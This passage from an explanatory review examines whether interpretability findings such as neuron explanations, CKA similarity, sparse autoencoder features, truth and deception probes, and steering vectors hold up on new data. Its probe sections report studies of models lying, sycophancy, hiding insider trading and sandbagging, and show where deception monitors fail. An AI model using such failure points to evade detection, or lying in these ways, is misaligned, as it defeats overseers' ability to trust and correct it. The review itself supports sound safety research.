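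AUROC failed the same test when the team used the concept's labels to predict whether a neuron was active. Suppose a neuron is active on one input in 1,000 and the explanation fits exactly those inputs. Doubling the number of labels mislabels about one in 1,000 of the other inputs, which lowers AUROC only from 1 to 0.9995 but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. This weakness of AUROC matters most for sparse autoencoder features, because training encourages them to be active on few inputs.

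Oikarinen and colleagues also want researchers to test an explanation on data they didn't use to write it. Untouched Quora questions would meet this requirement but couldn't reveal the dated events, so a researcher needs more than one corpus and a measure that accounts for inactive inputs.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study how much the explanation chosen for a neuron depends on the inputs. Choosing the best of many concepts for a neuron resembles choosing the best of many neurons for a concept, so Hoeffding's bound for *k* candidates applies, with *k* as the number of concepts. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, the 95% margin for accuracy is 2.3 points. The margin for AUROC also depends on how common the concept is, and is 23 points for a concept that appears in 1% of the images. The chosen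 concept's true score is at most twice the margin below the best concept's.

The team measures stability with the bootstrap, drawing many new datasets at random from the original one and repeating the analysis on each. Their method then gives a set of possible concepts for each neuron, with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. Like Hoeffding's bound, the guarantee covers only further images from the same source.

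In their motivating example, a neuron in a chest X-ray model seems to detect clouding of the lungs but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the markings usually accompany clouded lungs at that hospital, resampling its X-rays will keep producing the same wrong explanation.

### Whether two networks look alike

A claim that two networks represent inputs similarly also depends on which inputs are used. Researchers can't compare the networks neuron by neuron, because the twelfth neuron in one need not correspond to the twelfth in the other, and one network may have more neurons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing the relations between inputs instead. For each network, they take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs as a measure of how similarly the network represents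 the two. They then measure how well the two networks' dot products agree.

The resulting score is linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment. Let *X* be a table of the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let *Y* be the same table for the second network. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the networks arrange the inputs identically, apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale. It is 0 if no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately didn't make the score ignore the stretching of individual directions as well. They proved that a score which did so couldn't tell representations apart once each had as many independent directions as there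 were inputs.

If each network has only one activation, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two activations. Suppose one network records whether a review is favourable and the other records whether it contains an exclamation mark. On the film website, these two features agree for 90% of reviews and the correlation is 0.8, so CKA is 0.64. On the hotel site, the features are unrelated and CKA is 0. On the complaints site, they agree for only 10% of reviews and the correlation is −0.8, but CKA is again 0.64 because it ignores the sign. A researcher who used only film reviews would find the networks fairly similar, although they encode different things.

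Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the choice of dataset affects representational similarity between real networks. They examined the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that networks converge on a shared representation as they get better at their tasks, regardless of how they are trained. If researchers had tested this on only a few similar datasets, the convergence they found might be partly due to those datasets.

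The team compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, which included everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft and medical images. On each dataset, they computed linear CKA for every pair of models. They then correlated the lists of scores from two datasets at a time. A high correlation means that the pairs of models most alike on one dataset are also the most alike on the other.

The correlation averaged 0.756 across pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so one dataset's scores typically account for a little over half of the variation in another's. The correlation would stay the same if every score halved, so it doesn't measure whether the scores themselves carry over. The scores often changed between datasets, especially for pairs of models with middling similarity. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that similarities "rarely transfer", which describes the scores fairly but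 is too pessimistic about their order. They saw similar trends with a version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbours, and with representational similarity analysis, a related method from neuroscience.

The training method made the most difference. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities, even with other kinds of model. Image–text models, which learn from pictures paired with text, closely resembled one another. Similarity was least consistent between image–text models and supervised models, which learn to assign images to labelled classes. Architecture mattered little, and size had a modest effect.

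Ciernik and colleagues suspect that image–text and supervised models learn features tied to the categories in their training data, and that these features work less well on unfamiliar images. They also suggest that the choice of layer could have produced the difference, because they usually took the activations of self-supervised models from a pooling layer that may be further removed from the model's task. Training data is another possible cause, because only image–text models were trained on the largest datasets.

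The link between similarity and performance, and therefore whether good models converge, also depends partly on the dataset. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and the team found no accurate models that differed greatly. But on ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA.

### Autoencoder features that depend on the seed

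A sparse autoencoder adds another source of variation because its features come from its own training run. A random seed sets its initial weights, and a different seed can lead to different features. If a researcher trains two autoencoders on different corpora with different seeds, she can't tell whether the corpora or the seeds caused their features to differ.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave the autoencoders the same text in the same order so that only the seed differed. Each feature has encoder weights, which detect it in the activations, and decoder weights, which write it back. Paulo and Belrose matched the two autoencoders' features one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine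 similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

More seeds help less than one might expect. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have had no match. Some features must therefore appear in most runs and others in very few.

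Unmatched features can still be meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but any single run seems to miss many features that people can interpret.

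The amount of overlap also depends on the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added features and rose with longer training. It was also higher for designs that penalise activity than for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each input. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller autoencoders of a different design, which may explain why they found over 90% of features shared.

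Fresh data can't reveal this kind of instability. A feature from one run might respond to the same concept on ten new corpora and still be missing from an autoencoder trained with another seed. The researcher has to train the autoencoder again to find out.

Agreement between autoencoders can also mislead when they share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. "Archetypal" autoencoders are designed to be stable, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, similarly attribute their stability to a shared starting point.

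Brzozowski and Chung's remedy is to force the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder weights to equal 1. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders trained this way with different seeds agreed more closely, reconstructed the activations better and had far fewer features that never became active. Closer agreement alone doesn't show that the features belong to the model, because a constraint could lead every run to the same arbitrary answer, but the other two improvements would be surprising if the constraint were arbitrary.

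### Autoencoder features that depend on the corpus

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that autoencoders learn unreliable features when their training text is unlike anything the language model handles well, so they had each language model generate text from an empty prompt and trained an autoencoder on it. For comparison, they trained others on three collections of instructions and answers, which were unfamiliar to the Pythia models. They trained with two seeds on each corpus and counted the features that both runs learned.

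| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

With only two seeds per corpus, the first three figures for Pythia 1.4B are indistinguishable. The results for FLAN and for the larger model fit the team's hypothesis better, but those for ordinary web text don't fit it. For five other models, autoencoders trained on the model's own text shared fewer features than those trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, although the gap was sometimes tiny. The team attributes this to web text being varied enough to cover most of what the models can do, while the models' generated text covered less.

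Autoencoders trained on generated text did better on some other measures. In five of seven models, they had fewer "fake features", which Cho and colleagues define as features active on more than 10% of random token sequences. They also reconstructed activations more evenly across five test corpora than autoencoders trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

Every percentage in the table compares two seeds on the same corpus, so none of this directly shows how many features would change if the corpus changed. To measure the effect of the corpus, a researcher would have to train several autoencoders on each of two corpora, with a different seed for each autoencoder. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the Pile share 42% of their features. If one trained on the Pile and one trained on FineWeb share 40%, the corpus hardly matters, but if they share 15%, it matters a great deal. Without the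 42% for comparison, the researcher might attribute differences caused by the seed to the corpus.

The claim that a feature belongs to the model is strongest when the feature reappears both with new seeds and on new corpora. A feature that reappears with new seeds is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it may still reflect the corpus that all the runs used. If only the corpus changes, the feature may owe its form to a seed that the runs shared.

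A feature that fails to reappear may still describe something real in the activations. One autoencoder might have a single feature for favourable reviews, while another has separate features for praise of the acting and praise of the plot. Both could be accurate, but neither would show that the network itself divides sentiment that way. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

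## Probes trained on one dataset and tested on others

A probe makes a definite prediction for every input, whereas a list of top inputs can only suggest what a neuron responds to. A researcher with several labelled datasets can therefore train a probe on one and count its errors on the others. Many studies of truthfulness and deception in language models now do this. Probes with near-perfect scores on the dataset they were trained on often do no better than chance on some of the others.

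### The transfer matrix

The researcher fits a probe on dataset *i*, freezes it and scores it on dataset *j*. Doing this for every pair produces a transfer matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal holds same-source results, and the other cells show transfer.

A probe may score high on a dataset it wasn't trained on only because that dataset is easy. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a probe trained on a model's spontaneous lies and honest answers was 93% accurate on its own dataset and 98% accurate on a dataset where the model had lied on instruction. But a probe trained on the second dataset scored 100% on it. The fair comparison for a probe's score on a new dataset is therefore the score of a probe trained on that dataset.

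The result also depends on the layer. The 98% comes from layer 35, and the same transfer at layer 25 gave 82%. A researcher who picks the layer with the best transfer has used the test data, even if she never refits the probe.

She also has to freeze any rescaling. Researchers often rescale each activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting a probe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports transfer scores for deception probes using the means and standard deviations of the training data, and again using those of the test dataset. Someone who has to judge new answers as they arrive can use only the first method. The second uses the test inputs, though not their labels, so it serves as a diagnostic. If it succeeds where the first fails, the activations have probably shifted or stretched between the datasets.

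Two other designs fit the probe on several datasets at once.

| Design | Fitted on | Tested on | What success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source transfer | One dataset | A different dataset | What the probe learned from the first dataset also works on the second |
| Leaving one out | All datasets but one | The one left out | Fitting on this mixture finds a direction that works on a further dataset |
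| Joint training | Part of every dataset | The rest of every dataset | Some direction separates the classes in all of these datasets |

Testing a probe on a dataset left out of its training can expose cues that only help on the datasets it was trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes for how well people write in a language they are learning. Learners' topics depend on the exam questions, so a probe can use the topic to predict their level. This works when the training data includes every corpus, but is likely to fail on a left-out corpus with different exam questions.

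A dataset left out of training may still closely resemble one of the training datasets. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compares several designs for probes that estimate how uncertain a language model's answers are. One probe, which read a middle layer, kept 73% of its in-domain score when trained on a mixture of datasets that excluded the test dataset, but only 41% when trained on a single other dataset for the same task. A different kind of probe kept 27% with the mixture and 38% with the single dataset, so training on a mixture doesn't always help.

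### Early evidence for a truth direction

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models have linear directions that separate true statements from false ones and transfer across datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how much of this transfer the wording of the statements could explain. It trains a classifier on the same dataset as the probe, using only the words in the statements, then tests it on the same target dataset. When trained on statements comparing two numbers, this classifier had an accuracy of 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translation. The published probes on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model family, both reached 0.97, so wording can't explain their success.

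Another pair of datasets gave a much worse result. After training on "larger than" statements alone, the word-based classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because number words associated with true statements in training were associated with false ones in the test. The probe on the smaller Llama model scored 0.07 and may have learned something similar. The larger model's probe scored 0.55.

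Negation can reverse a probe in the same way. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on the original statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negated ones was about 0. They ranked almost every false statement above every true one, so the activations still separated the two classes, but in the opposite order. The early layers may represent whether the other words in a sentence belong together, regardless of "not". In the middle layers, the probes transferred well to negated statements.

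### The Truthfulness Spectrum study

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth directions on a wider range of material in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Five of their datasets each contain one type of true and false claim: definitional (what words mean), empirical (facts about the world), logical, fictional (such as whether Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the team removed poor ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

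Two further datasets contain more unusual kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, questions about science and mathematics. They then repeated each question with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a certain answer. The team counted a response as a lie when the model changed its original answer to agree with the expert.

In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. A false statement counts as honest because it does what the user asked, and a true one counts as a lie. The team also used three existing benchmarks in which models lie for a purpose, such as hiding insider trading.

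Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes fitted on any of the five ordinary types of truth worked well on the other four and on some of the benchmarks, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe fitted on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary types, so it ranked a false statement above a true one about 72% of the time. This could happen if the probe had partly learned factual truth, since its training labels counted true statements as lies.

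A probe that detected only factual truth would score close to 0 on the expectation-inverted dataset, because all the labels are reversed. The actual score was 0.55, so the instruction to play a dishonest person must have changed the activations that the probe reads.

Transfer to sycophantic lying also depended on the network's training. Probes fitted on four of the ordinary types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, before chat training, and 0.62 in the chat version. In a smaller Llama model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. The Qwen models showed a similar difference only when the team penalised large probe weights more heavily, so part of the pattern may depend on the fitting method.

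The probes' partial success on the three benchmarks is better evidence of how well they handle new sources than their good transfer among the five ordinary types. One language model wrote four of the five ordinary datasets from similar prompts, so they differ more in subject than in source. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer, the kind of probe and the way of averaging over tokens by their transfer scores on these five datasets. Other researchers built the three benchmarks, and the team didn't use them for tuning.

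### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best of the separate probes, even on the two kinds of lying where transfer had failed. They conclude that all the datasets share a direction that probes fitted on a single dataset don't find.

Suppose a network has four activations and a researcher has three datasets of true and false statements. The first activation averages 1 higher for true statements in every dataset. The second averages 3 higher for true statements in dataset 1 but is unrelated to truth in the other two. The third and fourth do the same for datasets 2 and 3, respectively. Within each class, the activations vary independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 1.

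Subtracting averages on dataset 1 gives the direction (1, 3, 0, 0). On dataset 2, the average scores for true and false statements then differ by only 1, while the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. The AUROC is

Φ(1 / (3.2 × √2)) = 0.59,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first activation alone would score 0.76 on all three datasets. But the probe gives more weight to the stronger local signal, much as the invented film-review probe followed exclamation marks.

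The table also shows what would happen if the shared activation were missing.

| Fitted on | Tested on | With the shared activation | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | Dataset 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Datasets 1 and 2 | Dataset 3 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| All three | Dataset 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The second row supports the argument that a shared direction can exist even when a probe fails to transfer. But the last row shows that a jointly trained probe can succeed without any shared signal, because it can add the three local signals together. The resulting direction separates true from false in all three datasets, so it is shared in that limited sense, but it would fail on a fourth dataset with its own signal.

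Testing on a dataset left out of training can distinguish the two cases, although with only two training datasets the difference is small, 0.62 against 0.50. With twenty training datasets, the first figure would rise to 0.72, because the local signals would get less weight while the shared signal kept the same weight. Something like this may explain a 2024 result that Ying and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but that probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly to new tasks.

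Ying and colleagues cross-validated their joint probe on the same datasets that supplied its training data, as in the last row of the table. Their result therefore shows that one direction can separate honest from dishonest statements across these datasets, but it doesn't show that the network has a single signal for truth. They suggest that their general directions may be combinations of narrower ones, partly because steering the model along the general direction didn't make it more truthful.

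The joint direction can't represent factual truth either, because to succeed on every dataset it has to rank true statements above false ones in the ordinary datasets and below them in the expectation-inverted one. It might represent whether a statement is honest in its context or whether it matches what the user expects.

The team also looked for narrower directions. They removed the joint direction from the activations, fitted another joint probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked on one dataset and were near chance on the rest. In a second experiment, they erased the information that predicted one type of truth and refitted the other probes, which still worked perfectly on their own datasets but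 transferred to only some of the others. So good transfer between two datasets doesn't show that they share all their truth directions.

The relationship between the probes' directions accounts for nearly all of the variation in transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity between two directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version that allows for how the test activations vary explained 98%. For probe weights *a* and *b*, and with Σ as the covariance of the test activations, it is

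*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*).

The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test dataset. The probe fitted on that dataset is nearly perfect, so another probe with similar scores must also do well, and the close fit isn't surprising. The formula also can't be used to predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset, because it requires a probe fitted on that dataset.

### Detecting unanswerable questions

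Sparse autoencoders might avoid some of these problems, because they learn their features without the probe's training labels. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* with "answerability", which is whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on two layers of Gemma 2. They looked for answerability features using 2,000 questions from a version of SQuAD in which some passages don't contain the answer. They also fitted linear probes directly on the activations.

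At layer 31, the best features classified about 80% of additional SQuAD questions correctly, and the linear probes about 90%. The team then tested both on four other datasets.

| Test dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Best SAE features | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage doesn't contain the answer | A few did well | About as good |
| BoolQ | The passage belongs to another yes/no question | Poor | No consistent success |
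| Equations | A variable has no value | Several did well | Did well |
| Celebrities | The named person isn't famous | A few did well | Poor |

The datasets don't all test the same kind of answerability. A SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer, whereas the celebrity questions depend on what the model already knows about an actor. Failure on the celebrity questions might show only that the network represents the two kinds differently. Heindrich and colleagues also measured accuracy with a slope and cut-off fitted on SQuAD, so some features may have ranked the questions in a new dataset well but had low accuracy because the cut-off was wrong for it.

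When the team searched each dataset separately, they found single features with over 80% accuracy for every one. At layer 20, however, the SQuAD search had not found the features that worked well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities. As with truthfulness, the failure came at least partly from the search. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single feature on the other datasets.

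The choice of training data had a large effect. When the team selected features and fitted probes on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, transfer generally got much worse. Even across ten different training samples from SQuAD, the linear probe's accuracy on the other datasets varied widely, although the ten probe directions were very similar. Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways made little difference to either method. Those tests changed only the style of the prompts, and on their own they would have made both methods look robust.

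Autoencoder features can transfer better when the concept stays the same. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers on many Gemma 2 features at once to recognise toxic text in five languages. Classifiers trained on English did moderately worse in each of the other languages than classifiers trained on that language. The test texts were in a new language but came from the same multilingual dataset and had the same kind of label.

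### Deception probes and changes of style

A deception probe may detect the situation in which a model lied rather than the lie itself. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one topic (geography, science or history) all had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so only the topic was new. *Rift* suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another as a stricter test.

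*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) varied both the kind of deception and the style of the answers. It used four sizes of Gemma 3, a later Google model, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The first dataset pairs honest answers to factual questions with answers the model gave when told to lie. The second contains role-played deception, and the third contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. The matrix gives AUROCs for the 4-billion-parameter model, then the 27-billion one.

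| Fitted on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The matrix can't establish Kumar's conclusion that no universal deception probe is possible, because each probe was trained on only one dataset and they could all have missed a shared direction. He also refitted the source probes at the layer that worked best for the target, but this didn't improve results overall for the two largest models. The size of the transfer gap in that analysis is uncertain, because its starting mean for the largest model is 0.602, while the off-diagonal scores in the matrix average 0.418.

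Kumar's other argument against a single direction for deception concerns principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most, in descending order. Probes that used only the first component had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80, while those that used the first five reached at least 0.90. But a logistic regression on all the activations also scores inputs along a single direction, and his reached at least 0.998 on instructed lies. The comparison of components only shows that this direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most.

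In the style tests, Kumar had the models answer honestly or falsely in eight styles, including pirate, child and robot. Probes fitted on plain answers had average AUROCs of 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, from the smallest model to the largest. He then fitted new probes for two of the models on plain answers plus four of the styles. On the other four styles, the new probes scored 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest.

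More varied training data improved the scores, but by less than the difference between 0.485 and 0.983. In the second experiment, probes fitted only on plain answers scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the four unseen styles, so the varied data added about 0.06 in each case. Kumar attributes the largest model's higher score with plain answers alone to a change of layer, from 27 to 34, which would mean that the layer mattered more than the added styles. That change doesn't explain the smaller model's higher score, which was up from an average of 0.778 on the same four styles in the first experiment.

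The answers in unseen styles also differed from the training data only in style. They used questions from the same pool, and a similar instruction to lie accompanied every false answer. In the original dataset, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. The probes detected both these answers and the successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for each group in the two models tested. Kumar acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the instruction. Testing this would require lies told without such an instruction.

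Training data can also be designed to break a known link between a cue and the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to distinguish test prompts from ordinary-use prompts. The standard probes classified over 94% of ordinary-use prompts in benchmark format as tests. Probes trained on pairs in which format and purpose varied separately distinguished the two kinds of prompt at every layer examined. This is good evidence that these probes did not rely on benchmark format, though they may have relied on other cues.

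### Restricting what a probe can use

Instead of adding training data, a researcher can limit which activations a probe can use. In the example with four activations, a probe restricted to the first would have an AUROC of 0.76 on every dataset. An unrestricted probe could reach 0.99 on the dataset it was trained on, but would do worse than the restricted probe on the others. It is difficult to choose the restriction without looking at the other datasets.

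In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception using Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a task. They calculated the first 100 principal components of the training activations and looked for a subset that would transfer.

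In one version, Yoo and Skapars repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on labelled examples from the target dataset. In another, GPT-5 mini, a language model, read the training examples with the highest and lowest scores on each component and rated how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two separate runs.

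| Probe | Target labels used | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by GPT-5 mini | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by target score | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted on the target | To fit the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the second insider-trading dataset, the unrestricted probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

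The third row shows that weights learned from role-play can work on the other datasets if the probe uses the right components. Yoo and Skapars chose those components partly by using the target labels, so they treat the scores as an upper bound on what a restricted probe could achieve. The second row is a fairer test of transfer, and it shows a substantial improvement on insider-trading reports. However, they studied all three targets while developing the method, so results on a dataset they had never examined would be more convincing. GPT-4o also labelled all four datasets, and any peculiarity in how it judges deception could help a probe transfer between them.

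Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used separate material to choose which directions their probes could use. They asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer questions as various characters, including a spin doctor, a whistleblower and a fact-checker, and averaged the activations for each character. The first principal component of these averages separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They then fitted probes using only an input's position along the first three components. They repeated the procedure with flattering and critical characters.

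Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, these probes usually transferred better than probes fitted on all the activations. The largest gains were between datasets where transfer had been weak. Some scores fell when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, or where transfer was already strong, which would be expected if the restriction removes local signals along with misleading ones. Results were broadly similar with a larger Llama model.

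Some cells in these matrices test a probe on data from the same source as its training data, because three of the five deception datasets come from one collection and three of the five sycophancy datasets come from another. The sycophancy test sets are also small, with 22 to 40 examples each. For a balanced set of 40, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15, so a modest gain in one cell could easily be due to chance.

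Mahadik and Skapars explored several families of deceptive characters before choosing the final set. If transfer scores influenced that choice, the coordinates depend partly on the test datasets, even though the calculation used none of their labels.

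## Interventions and predictions tested on unseen inputs

A probe that transfers to ten datasets shows that the network's activations carry some information in all ten, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation while the network is running and see what happens to the output. Because the original and altered runs differ only in that change, comparing them gives causal evidence, but only for the prompts tested.

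### Ablation, patching and steering

In ablation, the researcher sets a neuron, or the value along a direction, to zero or to its average over a corpus, and checks whether the network can still do the task. Activation patching copies a value from one run into another, as when Tigges and colleagues copied the sentiment value from a positive text to a negative one. In steering, the researcher adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt and checks whether the outputs shift towards a concept.

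Suppose a network classifies a review as favourable when two activations, A and B, add up to more than 1. For film reviews, both are 2 if the review is favourable and −2 if it is hostile. For hotel reviews, A takes the same values but B is always 0. Setting A to zero changes no verdicts on film reviews, because B is enough, but it turns every favourable verdict on hotel reviews into a hostile one. A researcher who used only film reviews could run a valid experiment and find that the network doesn't need A, but that result would be wrong for hotel reviews.

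The result can depend as much on the kind of ablation as on the kind of review. If she replaces A with its average, the replacement value depends on the corpus. When half of the hotel reviews are favourable, the average is 0 and the favourable reviews lose their verdict, as before. When nine-tenths are favourable, the average is 1.6, so the favourable reviews keep their verdict and the verdict on the hostile ones flips.

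If an ablation does harm, removing something else might have done as much. Networks pack many features into shared dimensions, so removing any set of directions destroys some information. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training, therefore compares its ablation with the removal of equally many random directions at the same layers. The team acknowledges that the random directions carry much less of the activations than the ones under study, so the comparison can't show whether removing any other heavily used directions would do the same harm. The team also acknowledges that it drew only one random set, so it doesn't know how much the result varies between sets.

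### Steering vectors on new prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested whether steering works on prompts unlike those used to extract the vector. For each dataset, they extracted a vector from the training split and measured its effect, which they called steerability, on the test split. They then repeated the measurement under four distribution shifts. Across concepts, steerability before and after the shifts was reasonably well correlated, which the team considered promising.

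Like the correlations between image datasets, this correlation doesn't show whether the effects kept their size. The team also calculated relative scores, leaving out cases where the original steerability was below 0.25 because dividing by such a small number would produce mostly noise. The relative scores therefore cover only concepts that were reasonably steerable to begin with.

Steerability was also consistent between a Llama model and a Qwen model. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset that supplied the vector. Another explanation is that both models represent the same concepts well. Comparing models can't separate these explanations if each concept has only one dataset. Separating them would take two separately collected datasets for the same concept.

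*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible reasons why steering often fails:

- The vector may be entangled with other features, so that adding it changes those too.
- A fixed shift may be too simple an approximation of the change that the concept requires.
- Different prompts may need shifts of very different sizes.
- The arrangement of the activations may itself change with the topic, style or task.

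The third problem can arise within a single corpus. In the toy network with a cut-off of 1.5, lowering every score by 3 reverses the verdict on a review that scores 4 but not on one that scores 6. The fourth problem is harder to detect, because a vector could work on every prompt in the original dataset and still point the wrong way in another dataset.

### 270 models and two rules for brackets

A researcher can also use a network's activations, without changing them, to predict what the network will do with inputs she hasn't yet shown it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each model learned to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false.

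Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also come after its partner. The team trained the models only on strings where the rules agree. For the final test, they saved 1,000 strings where the rules disagree.

| Example | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it could appear |
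|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training and familiar test strings |
| `()))` | False | False | Training and familiar test strings |
| `))((` | True | False | Unfamiliar test strings only |

The models differed in depth, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds, but their answers on unfamiliar strings varied widely. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule on every unfamiliar string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Another 18 labeled an unfamiliar string true if it began with "(" and false otherwise. These 18 can't have used that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Testing on more untouched strings of the familiar kinds would not have revealed these differences.

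Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, the parts that set how much a network draws on each earlier position. Reading from left to right, they marked every position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, which never happens in a properly nested string. They called a head hierarchical if its attention at the end of the string separated marked from unmarked positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

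No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule on most of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

The team also tested its predictions on held-out models, using AUROC to measure how well each method ranked models that followed the nesting rule above the rest. It held out 120 models at random in one test and all 30 models with a given combination of depth and weight decay in the other.

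| Basis for the prediction | Random held-out models | Unseen depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| A hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
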